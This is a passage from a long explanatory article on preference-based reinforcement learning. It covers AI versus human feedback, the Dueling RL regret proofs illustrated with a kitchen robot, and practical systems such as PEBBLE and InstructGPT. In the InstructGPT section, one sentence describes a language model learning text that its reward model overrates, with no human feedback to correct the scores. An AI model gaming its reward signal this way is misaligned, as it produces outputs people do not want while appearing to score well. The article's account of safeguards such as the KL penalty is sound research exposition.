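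*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* disputes how much the reinforcement learning step contributes. Developers of open models often collect demonstrations from one language model and preferences from a stronger one. The study attributes almost all of the improvement from reinforcement learning to the weakness of the model that wrote the demonstrations, so better demonstrations could have produced much of the same improvement. But this doesn't explain every case. In one of Lee and Phatale's experiments on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were exactly the same model, and raters still preferred the trained version 66 per cent of the time.

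Evidence from 2026 extends the approach to other tasks but hasn't replaced these comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field's statistics, still relies on Lee and Phatale's work to suggest that AI feedback can match human feedback for summaries and dialogue. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes a small reward model that judges how tutors respond to pupils' mistakes. The model predicted human choices with 69 per cent accuracy when trained only on generated preferences, and 74 per cent when existing data was added. The test set had 414 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and some of the pairs had only one person's label.

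Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known. He reports that professional workforces still produce data for the most popular language models, while many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or existing reward models.

### A new judgement at every step

A language model can compare responses immediately, so it can be asked for comparisons at every step of training, as provably efficient algorithms typically require. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, tried this with methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the preferred response in each pair without fitting a reward model. DPO normally uses a fixed set of comparisons, often between responses that a different model wrote. In the online version,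 the model being trained writes two responses to each prompt in a batch, another language model picks the better of each pair, and the program updates the model being trained before the next batch.

Each training step used 128 pairs, and the model's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 judgements. A person taking ten seconds per judgement would need about 711 hours, and training would have to pause 2,000 times for answers.

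Human raters preferred summaries from online DPO in 64 per cent of comparisons and those from ordinary DPO in 8 per cent, with the rest tied. Online DPO also won by 59 to 20 per cent on helpfulness and by 60 to 4 on harmlessness. It learned from a large AI judge during training, while ordinary DPO learned from human labels collected beforehand, so the experiment changed both who judged and when. Another comparison comes closer to isolating the timing, although the two systems still used different learning algorithms. Raters chose among summaries from four systems, including online DPO and an RLAIF system whose reward model had learned from the same AI judge before training began. They picked online DPO 58 per cent of the time and RLAIF 3 per cent.

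In one experiment, training on a small model's judgements of new answers worked no better than training on old judgements from people. When Guo and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge instead of the largest, online DPO's win rate against ordinary DPO on summaries fell from 82 to 36 per cent, according to an automatic evaluator. Human raters saw less difference, giving the two systems average scores of 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5.

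Most of these experiments trained a small model with a much larger judge, which a developer training its largest model wouldn't have. But Guo and colleagues tried the reverse on helpfulness, using the smallest PaLM 2 model to judge a larger one. According to the automatic evaluator, the trained model beat its starting point 77 per cent of the time and beat ordinary DPO 59 per cent of the time. They argue that a smaller judge can work because choosing between responses is easier than writing them, which is also the usual reason for asking people to compare.

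### What people still have to supply

The results for summaries and dialogue are good evidence against the claim that a person must supply every label. A weaker claim is that human judgement must enter somewhere, whether in the principles that guide the judge, in checks on the finished model, or in labels used to find the judge's biases.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a short instruction changed the goal without any new labeled data. When they told the judge to prefer responses that were "helpful and very short", the average length fell from about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 40. Human raters' quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26, only just above the starting model's 3.19. Someone still had to decide how much quality to give up for brevity.

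There is also a statistical argument for keeping some human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI judge's probability of preferring a response and the human probability. AI labels alone, however many there are, can reveal only the judge's probability, so the paper studies a small set of human labels alongside a larger set of AI labels. Suppose, for example, that people prefer the longer response in 60 per cent of a sample of pairs, and the judge prefers it in 70 per cent of the same pairs. A developer could use the difference to correct the judge's other labels. With 400 human labels, the 60 per cent figure has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and more AI labels wouldn't reduce it.

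This argument supports the weaker claim only when the aim is to match people's preferences. When the task is arithmetic, a program can check the answer, and human judgement is needed mainly to choose the task and the test. All of these experiments used some human input, so they don't show how little would be enough. Lee, Phatale and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in areas such as medicine and law, where a biased model could do serious harm, but their experiments didn't test those areas.

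Human labels need checking too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review that found that most major RLHF papers give no agreement statistics in their methodology sections. Without these statistics, readers will find it hard to tell how good an AI judge is. A perfect judge would match a single labeler's answers about 84 per cent of the time if InstructGPT's labelers disagreed only because each made random mistakes. If they disagreed because they were evenly split on 55 per cent of pairs, no judge could be expected to match more than about 73 per cent of a labeler's answers.

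## How do the provably efficient algorithms work?

A judge can compare only the runs that an algorithm presents. If the kitchen robot always gets stuck at the door, comparisons of its runs can't show whether the owner would accept a few spills for a faster delivery. An algorithm with a proof of efficiency therefore has to select which actions to try as well as which runs to have compared, and its choices have to work in every environment that the proof covers.

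*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) presents an algorithm that chooses two policies together in each round, runs each once and requests feedback on which run was better.

### One round with the kitchen robot

The algorithm describes each run with a few numbers, called features. For the kitchen robot, these could be whether it reached the table (1 or 0) and how many steps had a spill. The return is a weighted sum of the features, here 3 times the first minus 1 times the second. The algorithm knows the features but has to infer the weights from the owner's answers. Suppose for now that it also knows how the wheels slip, so it can calculate a policy's average features without running it. Four of its many possible policies might look like this:

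| Policy | Runs that reach the table | Average spills | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Careful | 80% | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| Brisk | 82% | 0.55 | 1.91 |
| Parked | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The algorithm can't see the last column, because it doesn't know the weights.

A round begins with a fit to all the answers so far. The algorithm finds the most likely weights, then marks out a region around them that contains the true weights with high probability. Statisticians call this region a confidence set. Suppose it puts the reward for reaching the table between 2 and 4, and the cost of a spill between 0 and 2. (The real region is an ellipsoid, but a box makes the arithmetic easier.)

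The algorithm then discards every policy that can't be the best. For any weights in the confidence set, the careful policy is worth at least 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.6. The parked policy is always worth 0, so the algorithm discards it. The fast policy is better than the careful one if the penalty for spills is small and worse if it is large, so the algorithm keeps both. It also keeps the brisk policy. As long as the true weights lie in the confidence set, the algorithm never discards the best policy. Researchers call this approach optimism in the face of uncertainty, because the algorithm treats each policy as possibly the best until the data rule it out.

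An optimistic algorithm that receives numerical rewards can run the policy with the highest plausible value, but one that receives comparisons also needs a second policy that differs from the first. Depending on the weights, the brisk policy could be worth between 0.06 less and 0.08 more than the careful one, so the algorithm would learn very little from comparing them. The fast policy could be worth between 2.6 less and 0.8 more than the careful one. This is the widest range of any candidate pair, so the algorithm picks fast and careful.

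The robot makes one run with each policy, the owner chooses the better run, and the algorithm fits the weights again. One answer barely changes the box. After many answers, the penalty for a spill might lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The algorithm then drops the fast policy, because it is worth at least 0.4 less than the careful one whatever the table is worth. The careful and brisk policies remain. Their values differ by at most 0.04, so it hardly matters which one the robot uses.

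Pacchiano and colleagues also give a version for a robot whose wheels slip in unknown ways. It counts how often the robot has taken each action in each state, and uses these counts to estimate where the action leads. It then adds an allowance to each policy's plausible value. The allowance shrinks as the counts grow, roughly in inverse proportion to their square root, so an action the robot has tried 4 times gets about five times the allowance of one it has tried 100 times. Policies that pass through unfamiliar parts of the kitchen therefore remain candidates, and the algorithm favours pairs of policies that would provide information about the kitchen, the owner's wishes or both.

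### Why the proof needs an answer in every round

The proof bounds regret, the total value lost during learning. Because the robot runs two policies per round, Pacchiano and colleagues count a round's loss as the average of the two policies' losses. In the table, the brisk policy is the best of the four. The fast policy is worth 0.91 less than the brisk one and the careful policy 0.01 less, so a round with this pair adds 0.46 to the regret.

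The algorithm doesn't know these losses, but the proof can still limit them. The best policy is among the candidates, and so is the fast one. The fast policy would not be a candidate if the data showed that it was clearly worse than the best, so its loss can't be much larger than the uncertainty about how the two compare. The algorithm also chose the pair with the greatest uncertainty, so it is at least as unsure about fast against careful as about fast against the best. This gives the central inequality of the proof:

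loss in a round ≤ C × uncertainty about the pair just compared,

where C depends on the size of the confidence set.

The rest of the proof shows that this uncertainty can't stay high for long. Let x be the difference between the average features of two policies, and let V be a matrix that adds up xxᵀ for all the pairs compared so far, plus a small constant term. The uncertainty about a new pair is then √(xᵀV⁻¹x). In the simplest case, there is only one feature and every pair differs by one spill. After n answers, V is about n and the uncertainty is about 1/√n, which shrinks at the same rate as a standard error. Adding this up over T rounds gives

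1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T < 2√T.

If C were 1, the robot would lose less than 20 in its first 100 rounds and less than 200 in its first 10,000, so the upper limit on its average loss per round would fall from 0.2 to 0.02.

With d features, the algorithm may have to learn about d separate directions. Pacchiano and colleagues use a standard result that the squared uncertainties sum to at most 2d log(1 + TB/d), where B is the maximum length of a feature vector. The uncertainties therefore sum to at most the square root of the product of T and that bound. Since C grows with κ and √d, the part of the regret that comes from learning the owner's wishes grows as κd√T, up to logarithmic factors. Pacchiano and colleagues note that d√T nearly matches a known lower limit for similar problems, so other algorithms couldn't improve much on that factor.

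The proof allows the algorithm to choose an uncertain pair only because an answer about that pair immediately makes it less uncertain, so the argument fails if nobody answers. If the robot runs the fast and careful policies while the owner is out, the confidence set for the weights stays the same, and the algorithm has no new reason to drop the fast policy. It may keep picking the same pair, losing another 0.46 each time, until the owner comes back.

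This reasoning shows that one answer per round is enough, but fewer might also be enough. It also depends on counting losses during learning. If the robot practised in a simulator, the owner might not care how much water it spilled there, as long as the final policy was good.

### What the guarantee assumes, and how many answers it needs

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, convert the regret bound into a number of samples. If the algorithm stops after T rounds and picks one of its past policies at random, the expected shortfall is the total regret divided by T. For the part that comes from learning the reward, this is κd√T/T, or κd/√T, which falls to ε once T reaches κ²d²/ε². Treating the cost of learning the transitions in the same way gives a total of order

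(|S|²|A|d + κ²d²) / ε².

Here |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, d the number of features, and ε the permitted shortfall in value. The factor κ measures how little a comparison can reveal. The formula counts both pairs of runs and human answers, since each pair comes with a question. Zhan and colleagues leave out the horizon and the limits on the size of the features and weights, so the formula shows how the requirement grows but not how many pairs a real project would need.

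The first term comes from learning how the environment responds to actions, and the second from learning the reward. Suppose the kitchen has 100 states, and the robot has four actions and two features. The first term is 100² × 4 × 2 = 80,000. If κ is 5, the second is only 100. People would then give almost all their answers about runs that the robot needed to learn how its wheels slip, which it could have learned without human feedback. Zhan and colleagues' own algorithm, which explores before it asks for any feedback, needs answers only for the second term.

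The guarantee also depends on the demanding assumptions that someone can list the features in advance and that the robot can measure them. The kitchen robot needed preferences partly because it had no way to detect spills. The designer could avoid choosing features by using one for every combination of state and action, which records how often a run visits that combination. But this would increase the number of features from two to 400, and the second term grows with the square of that number.

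The features can also describe a whole run, not just single steps. An owner who has to fetch the mop after any spill may care only about whether the robot spilled at all. A single feature of the run can express this, but a sum of rewards for individual steps can't if the state doesn't record earlier spills. The best policy may then depend on what has already happened, since a robot that has spilled once no longer has a reason to drive slowly.

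The owner's answers have to follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same weights throughout. They would not if the owner sometimes pressed the wrong button regardless of the gap, as Christiano and colleagues assumed human judges do. There also have to be few enough states for the robot to visit and count. This is possible in a small grid but not for a robot that sees through a camera, because almost every image is new.

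"Efficient" here means that the algorithms need few samples, not that they run quickly. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm has to find the most uncertain pair among the policies that could still be best. With 100 states and four actions, there are about 10⁶⁰ ways to assign an action to each state, and even more policies if actions can depend on the past. The proofs assume that a computer can do this search, and the paper has no experiments.

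### Why a landslide tells the algorithm so little

The sample requirement includes κ because a comparison with an obvious winner gives little information about how much better the winner is. The formula for κ follows from the slope of the logistic function.

Write x for the difference in return and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) for the probability that the better run wins. The slope of this curve, σ′(x), is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). Since 1 − σ(x) equals 1/(1 + eˣ),

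1/σ′(x) = (1 + e⁻ˣ)(1 + eˣ) = 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ.

This number converts a small error in the estimated probability into an error in the estimated difference in return. The number is 4 when two runs are equally good, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the probability becomes an error of 0.004 in the difference in return. When their returns differ by 5, the same error in the probability becomes an error of about 0.15.

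The bound uses the largest value of 1/σ′(x) that could occur. If all returns lie between 0 and r_max, two returns differ by at most r_max, so

κ = 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max).

In the earlier example with a single pair of runs, a hundred judges estimated a gap of 1 with a standard error of about 0.23. With n judges, the squared standard error is 1/(nσ′(x)), so the number of judges needed for the same precision is proportional to 1/σ′(x).

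| Gap (equal to r_max) | Chance that the better run wins | κ | Judges for a standard error of 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | about 5 | 100 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 150 | about 3,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 22,000 | about 430,000 |

At a gap of 10, about one judge in 22,000 prefers the worse run. If a thousand judges all agree, the algorithm can't distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 15.

Zhan and colleagues print a formula with exp(2r_max) in place of exp(r_max). For an r_max of 10, it gives about 485 million instead of 22,000. They define κ using differences of at most r_max, and later in the same paper they give its growth as exp(r_max), which agrees with the direct calculation above. The printed formula would be correct if returns could range from −r_max to r_max.

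Even the kitchen robot has a large κ. In its worst run, it spills at all ten steps and never reaches the table, for a return of −10. Its best return is 3. This range of 13 makes κ about 440,000, and the sample requirement contains κ squared, which is about 200 billion.

A real owner wouldn't need to answer that many questions, because the bound assumes the largest possible gap for every comparison. The algorithm drops terrible policies early and then mostly compares policies that are closer together. The example with judges also involves only κ, not κ², which suggests that the bound is high partly because of how it was proved. Still, the formula correctly implies that comparisons with an obvious winner are a poor way to measure rewards.

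### Other ways to choose the comparison

An algorithm can also choose its comparisons without searching through pairs of policies. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that keeps one probability distribution over the possible rewards and another over the ways the environment might respond to actions. In each round, the algorithm draws one reward function and one set of transitions at random from these distributions and calculates the best policy for them. It does this twice to get two policies, then runs both, and a person judges which run was better. While the distributions are spread out, the two draws tend to differ, and so do the policies. As the distributions narrow, both draws lead to the best policy. Each round requires solving only two ordinary planning problems, which a computer can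 do quickly for a small kitchen.

Novoseller and colleagues ask for a preference after every pair of runs because they assume that a run is as hard to obtain as a preference, as it might be when a robot works directly with a person. An algorithm then can't save much effort by doing extra runs without asking. They contrast this with deep learning methods, which are typically designed for settings where thousands of simulated runs are easy to obtain.

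The proof replaces the Bradley–Terry model with a straight line, so the probability of winning rises by the same amount for each extra unit of return. Because the slope is constant, κ disappears from the bound. But a probability can't exceed 1, so the line must be nearly flat when returns span a wide range. For the kitchen robot's range of 13, a run with one spill could beat a run with two at most 54 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent under the Bradley–Terry model.

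In the long run, this method's regret over T steps grows as S√(2AT log A), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Novoseller and colleagues defend having only a long-run guarantee by pointing out that the algorithm observes every state transition directly but must infer rewards from a single answer about a whole run. They therefore expect it to learn the transitions much faster than the rewards.

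In simulations by Novoseller and colleagues, the method did nearly as well as a similar algorithm that received the true reward at every step, even when the simulated judge followed the Bradley–Terry model. One test, RiverSwim, has a small reward that is easy to find and a larger one that is hard to reach. Most versions of the method did better there with a moderately noisy judge than with a nearly perfect one. Until the algorithm finds the large reward, a nearly perfect judge consistently favours the small one, which makes the poor policy harder to escape.

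Xu and colleagues solve the problem one state at a time. Their algorithm uses a simulator that can place the robot in any state, and it works backwards from the last step. In each state, it compares two runs that begin with different actions and then follow the best policy found so far for the remaining steps. A dueling bandit method decides which actions to compare next. Mistakes can add up over H steps, so the action chosen in each state has to be within ε/H of the best. Finding such an action among A options takes about A(H/ε)² comparisons. Repeating this for S states gives H²SA/ε², the total that Xu and colleagues prove.

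Without a simulator, the robot has to drive to each state before it can compare actions there. Xu and colleagues give it an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the chosen state, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns how to get there. The owner gets a question only after two runs have passed through that state, so many runs need no answer. But the bandit method needs each answer before it can choose the next pair of actions. When ε is small, one version of the algorithm takes fewer steps than the other by a factor of about H/ε, but it needs more comparisons by a factor of about S/H. For a kitchen with 100 states (S) and a horizon of ten (H), that means about ten times as many questions.

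This method only has to determine which action wins in each state, not by how much, so its bound contains no κ. It instead assumes that a better policy wins more often than it loses, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value. The version with the H²SA/ε² bound also assumes strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if policy X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then X beats Z at least as often as X beats Y, and at least as often as Y beats Z.

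Random transitions can break these assumptions even if the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. A policy with rare but large successes can lose most comparisons to a less valuable one, as in the earlier example where the better policy won only 34 per cent of the time. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm estimates the weights behind the returns and can average over the rare successes, but its guarantee weakens as κ grows.

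Xu and colleagues also tested their algorithm against Novoseller's on a 4 × 4 grid and on random problems with 20 states, and theirs found better policies. The comparison somewhat favours Xu's method because it scored only the final policy, while Novoseller's algorithm is designed to limit losses during learning.

All these algorithms depend on short lists of states or features. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) extends *Dueling RL*'s approach to more general models of the environment and of the judge's preferences. In each episode, its algorithm fits both models to the data, keeps the policies that could be nearly optimal, runs the most informative pair of these policies and observes a preference between the results. The number of samples it needs depends on the eluder dimension of the models. This is the length of the longest sequence of observations in which, for each one, two of the allowed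 models agree closely on all the earlier observations but clearly disagree about that one.

If the return is a weighted sum of two features, two suitable observations without noise determine both weights. The learner can then predict every other return, so the eluder dimension is about 2. If the model is a table of a thousand unrelated numbers, the learner can't predict any entry from the others, so the dimension is about 1,000. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the class of models is broad enough to include the true one but constrained enough that the learner can learn about many other behaviours from one answer.

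*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first considers a learner that sees one number for each whole run instead of a reward at each step. Its algorithm can also learn from comparisons of runs, with the same guarantee on the number of samples. The main change is to the formula for fitting the reward, which has to guard against overestimating the best policy's value because comparisons show only differences between runs.

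### Can an algorithm avoid the exponential cost?

Zhan and colleagues reduce κ by asking the judge a different question. In one version of their method, the judge sees a single state and picks the better of two actions, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. κ then depends on how much value one wrong action can lose. If no wrong turn loses the kitchen robot more than 1, κ is about 5 even when the returns of whole runs range over 10. κ still grows exponentially with that loss, so it is very large if a single mistake can be disastrous. The judge also has to foresee the rest of the run. An owner who can easily tell which of two finished deliveries was better may not know whether the robot should have turned left at the fridge.

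*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps comparisons of complete answers but changes what the algorithm compares them with. It studies language models that respond to a prompt and receive rewards within a range of R_max. A wide range is realistic when a question has one correct answer, because judges almost always prefer a right answer to a wrong one. According to Chen and colleagues, all earlier guarantees for this setting grew exponentially with the range, and some researchers suspected that exponential growth was unavoidable.

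Suppose a poor response has a reward of 0, a good one has 9 and the best has 10. When compared with the poor response, the good one is preferred 99.988 per cent of the time and the best 99.995 per cent, so an algorithm would need a huge number of comparisons to tell the good and best responses apart. When compared with another response with a reward of 9, the good one is preferred 50 per cent of the time and the best 73 per cent, so a few dozen comparisons could reveal the difference. Many earlier algorithms drew one response in each pair from the original model, which makes the comparisons less informative as the trained model improves.

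Chen and colleagues' algorithm replaces the opponent in stages, starting with the original model. Each stage trains a new model to win as often as possible against the current opponent, and that model becomes the next opponent. A response that wins 73 per cent of the time has a reward about 1 higher than its opponent's, so training against even a weak opponent can lead to some improvement. After about R_max stages, the opponent is close enough to the best model for comparisons to be informative. Within each stage, the algorithm is optimistic about the chance of beating the opponent, whereas earlier methods were optimistic about the reward itself.

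The number of samples then grows as dR_max⁷/ε², up to logarithmic factors. R_max⁷ is still large. For a range of 5, it is about 78,000, compared with about 23,000 for κ² in the *Dueling RL* bound, but κ² grows much faster. For a range of 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million and κ² is 485 million. For a range of 20, R_max⁷ is about 1.3 billion and κ² is more than 10¹⁷. These figures compare only how fast the bounds grow, because the two bounds have different settings and leave out different constants.

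The result doesn't yet cover the kitchen robot, because Chen and colleagues treat a whole response as a single choice, so their algorithm doesn't have to learn where a sequence of actions leads. They leave open whether the method extends to decisions made one token at a time or to conversations with several turns. Their main proof also assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is a weighted sum of known features, though they extend the result to more general models.

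Their experiments support the method less strongly than the theory does. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for three rounds, using a reward model as the judge. On new prompts of the same kind, with the same judge, their method had a win rate of 73.3 per cent. XPO, an earlier method that also explores deliberately, reached 73.0 per cent, and DPO with fresh comparisons in each round reached 72.4 per cent. The gap was wider on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test with a different judge, where their method scored 40.1, XPO 38.2 and DPO 36.1. The version they trained leaves out part of the exploration term, because generating new responses for it was too slow. They prove that this shortcut keeps essentially the same guarantee if the algorithm penalises departures from the original model only very lightly.

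Another experiment tested the choice of opponent more directly, using repeated rounds of DPO. After three rounds, a model trained on pairs of its own latest responses beat the original model 91.2 per cent of the time, compared with 89.4 per cent when one response in each pair came from the original model. Chen and colleagues report that average rewards showed a much clearer advantage for the first approach, but in their table the second approach has the higher third-round average. They may have swapped the two numbers, since the average printed for the second approach matches the one given elsewhere in the paper for ordinary repeated DPO.

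## When do the methods used in practice ask people for feedback?

The algorithm in *Dueling RL* runs two policies and waits for an answer before deciding what to run next. Three influential systems built on neural networks let the agent do much more between answers. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system sent out questions throughout training, but the agent never waited for a reply. PEBBLE (2021) paused every few thousand steps for a session of questions. InstructGPT (2022) relied mostly on judgements people had made before its reinforcement learning began.

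### A steady stream of questions

Christiano and colleagues ran the three parts of the usual loop at the same time: training the policy, asking people about pairs of clips and fitting the reward model. They fitted the reward model to all the answers so far for the simulated robots and to the latest 3,000 for Atari games. If a contractor stopped answering for a while, the agent kept training with its current reward model. If contractors worked through the clips too quickly, they got an error message and had to wait a minute for more.

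The questions came fastest at the start. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons (175 out of 700) showed an untrained policy moving at random. After T steps of training, the rate of new questions was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000),

so it had halved by step 2 million and halved again by step 6 million. Christiano and colleagues wanted a decent reward model from the beginning, but they also needed later answers to cover the new situations that the agent reached as it improved. For Atari, the first 500 of 5,500 comparisons showed an untrained policy. The researchers trained the reward model on these before the agent started learning, so that it wouldn't settle into a bad policy based on meaningless scores. The rate then fell more slowly, with 5 million in place of 2 million in the formula.

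People took three to five seconds to answer each question, and each experiment required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. Each question showed two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 questions covered at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55 per cent of the run, and the reward model scored the rest. This agrees with the researchers' own figure of less than 1 per cent.

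To choose its questions, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and asked people to compare the ones on which the three models disagreed most. The paper calls this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

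The researchers tested the system on eight simulated robot tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. With 700 answers, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from a program that knew the true reward, it did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for movements that usually lead to success. Answers from people ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on the Ant task, where they were more useful.

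The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 answers from the program, the agent came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but it never caught up on Breakout and Space Invaders. 5,500 answers from people often worked about as well as 3,300 from the program. On Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the real score. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, but the contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking. All the results with people come from a single run per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

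### Sessions of questions

The early questions in this system show an agent that can't yet do anything, and a teacher has little reason to prefer one clip of random twitching to another. Lee and colleagues therefore had PEBBLE explore before asking anything. For its first 10,000 steps, the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike the ones it has already visited. The aim is to maximise the entropy of the states, a measure of how widely the agent's visits are spread:

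H(s) = −E[log p(s)],

where p(s) is the probability of visiting state s. The agent doesn't know these probabilities, so PEBBLE uses a substitute. It finds the k-th nearest state in the agent's memory and pays the logarithm of the distance to it. If the kitchen robot's state were just its position, it would earn log 2, or about 0.69, when that remembered position was 2 metres away, but −2.3 when it was 10 centimetres away. The robot would therefore head for the corners it hadn't seen.

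The teacher then answers M questions every K steps. For the walking and running tasks, K was 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes. With a total budget of 1,400 questions, M was 140 for the two-legged Walker and the Cheetah (ten sessions) and 70 for the four-legged Quadruped (twenty sessions). PEBBLE usually picks the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50–50. After each session, it fits the reward model to all the answers so far, and the agent goes back to practising, which doesn't require the teacher until the next session.

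PEBBLE also makes more use of the agent's past experience. Christiano and colleagues had trained their agents with on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's latest steps and then discard them. These algorithms cope well with a changing reward model because they never reuse old rewards, but they need a great many steps. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores the agent's steps in a memory and learns from them repeatedly. Each stored step includes a reward from the reward model in use at the time.

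Suppose after the first session the reward model gives the kitchen robot 0.5 for taking the corner by the fridge at full speed. In the second session, the owner keeps rejecting clips with spills at that corner, and the updated model gives −0.5. The memory still holds hundreds of fast turns marked 0.5, so the robot would learn from contradictory rewards for the same action. PEBBLE avoids this by recalculating the reward of every stored step each time it updates the reward model. This relabelling takes some computation, but no extra steps by the robot or answers from the owner.

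PEBBLE, given 1,400 answers from a program, performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward on all three locomotion tasks (Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped). Lee and colleagues also rebuilt Christiano's method around a newer on-policy algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Even with up to 2,100 answers, this version did not match PPO trained on the true reward.

PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, but it used far more answers. The budget was 2,500 to 10,000 answers for four of the tasks, 25,000 for opening a drawer, and 50,000 for sweeping an object into a target. At four seconds each, 50,000 answers would take a person about 56 hours, over some 390 sessions.

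Lee and colleagues tested the contributions of relabelling and exploration on the Quadruped. Relabelling improved performance considerably, though they tested it on only this task. Adding the exploration phase made the agent learn faster and finish with a better gait, which they attribute to the teacher seeing more varied behaviour. Better questions may not be the only reason, because exploration also gives SAC varied stored steps to learn from. The PPO version can't reuse old steps, yet exploration still improved it on the Quadruped and the Walker. This suggests that the benefit doesn't depend entirely on the stored steps, though the PPO agent may also have gained from starting with a policy that could already move.

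The researchers acted as teachers themselves for behaviours that had no reward formula, and never needed more than an hour. They taught the Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200 questions and the Hopper to do a backflip with 50. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 questions to teach the backflip. The comparison is only a rough measure of the improvement, because the two teams used different teachers and didn't measure the quality of the flips.

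### Judgements first, then reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues first had about 40 contractors write demonstrations, or good responses to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting supervised model already followed instructions fairly well, so InstructGPT didn't need an exploration phase to produce responses worth asking people to judge.

The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The dataset therefore held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties.

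These pairs all come from one ranking. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass, because each response appeared in several pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

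In the last stage, the supervised model was trained further on about 31,000 customer prompts that had no human labels. It generated 256,000 responses, about eight per prompt. The reward model scored each one, and PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody judged these responses during training, so if the language model had learned to produce a kind of text that the reward model overrated, no new human feedback would have corrected the scores.

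To limit this risk, the researchers added a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the supervised model. For a prompt x and a response y, PPO maximised

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ),

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model does. With their β of 0.02, a response of 100 tokens, each twice as likely as before, costs 0.02 × 100 × log 2, or about 1.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one response has to beat another 80 per cent of the time to score 1.4 more. The model can therefore change a lot if people would clearly like the result, but it can't drift far for a small gain in score. The penalty also keeps its responses fairly close to the kind that people ranked, where the reward model ought to be most reliable.

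The main InstructGPT models also continued to train on ordinary text prediction during this stage, because PPO alone had lowered scores on some standard language tests.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time (95% interval ±3 points). When GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers, they preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4). Both figures include the effect of the demonstrations InstructGPT was trained on. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model, which had learned only from demonstrations, 73.4% of the time (±2), and this comes closer to measuring what the rankings and PPO added. These labelers had also supplied the training data, but a separate group who hadn't supplied any preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

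People made some of the comparisons for InstructGPT after one round of reinforcement learning, before the final reward model was ready. Most of the responses they ranked came from supervised models, but some came from models already trained with PPO. Ouyang and colleagues note that the ranking and PPO stages "can be iterated continuously", with people comparing new responses from the best model so far.

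### Scripted teachers and real ones

The program that gave PEBBLE its 1,400 answers is called a scripted teacher. It looks up the true reward of both clips and picks the clip with the higher total. Most PbRL experiments on simulated robots rely on such programs, because they answer immediately and the researchers can score the finished agent on the same reward. According to Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, many recent advances have been tested only this way. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) calls the scripted teacher a compromise, made because people can't give feedback immediately, and uses a language model instead.

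A teacher that never errs is unrealistic, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six scripted teachers, five of which have a human weakness or habit:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher return |
| Stoc | Picks at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
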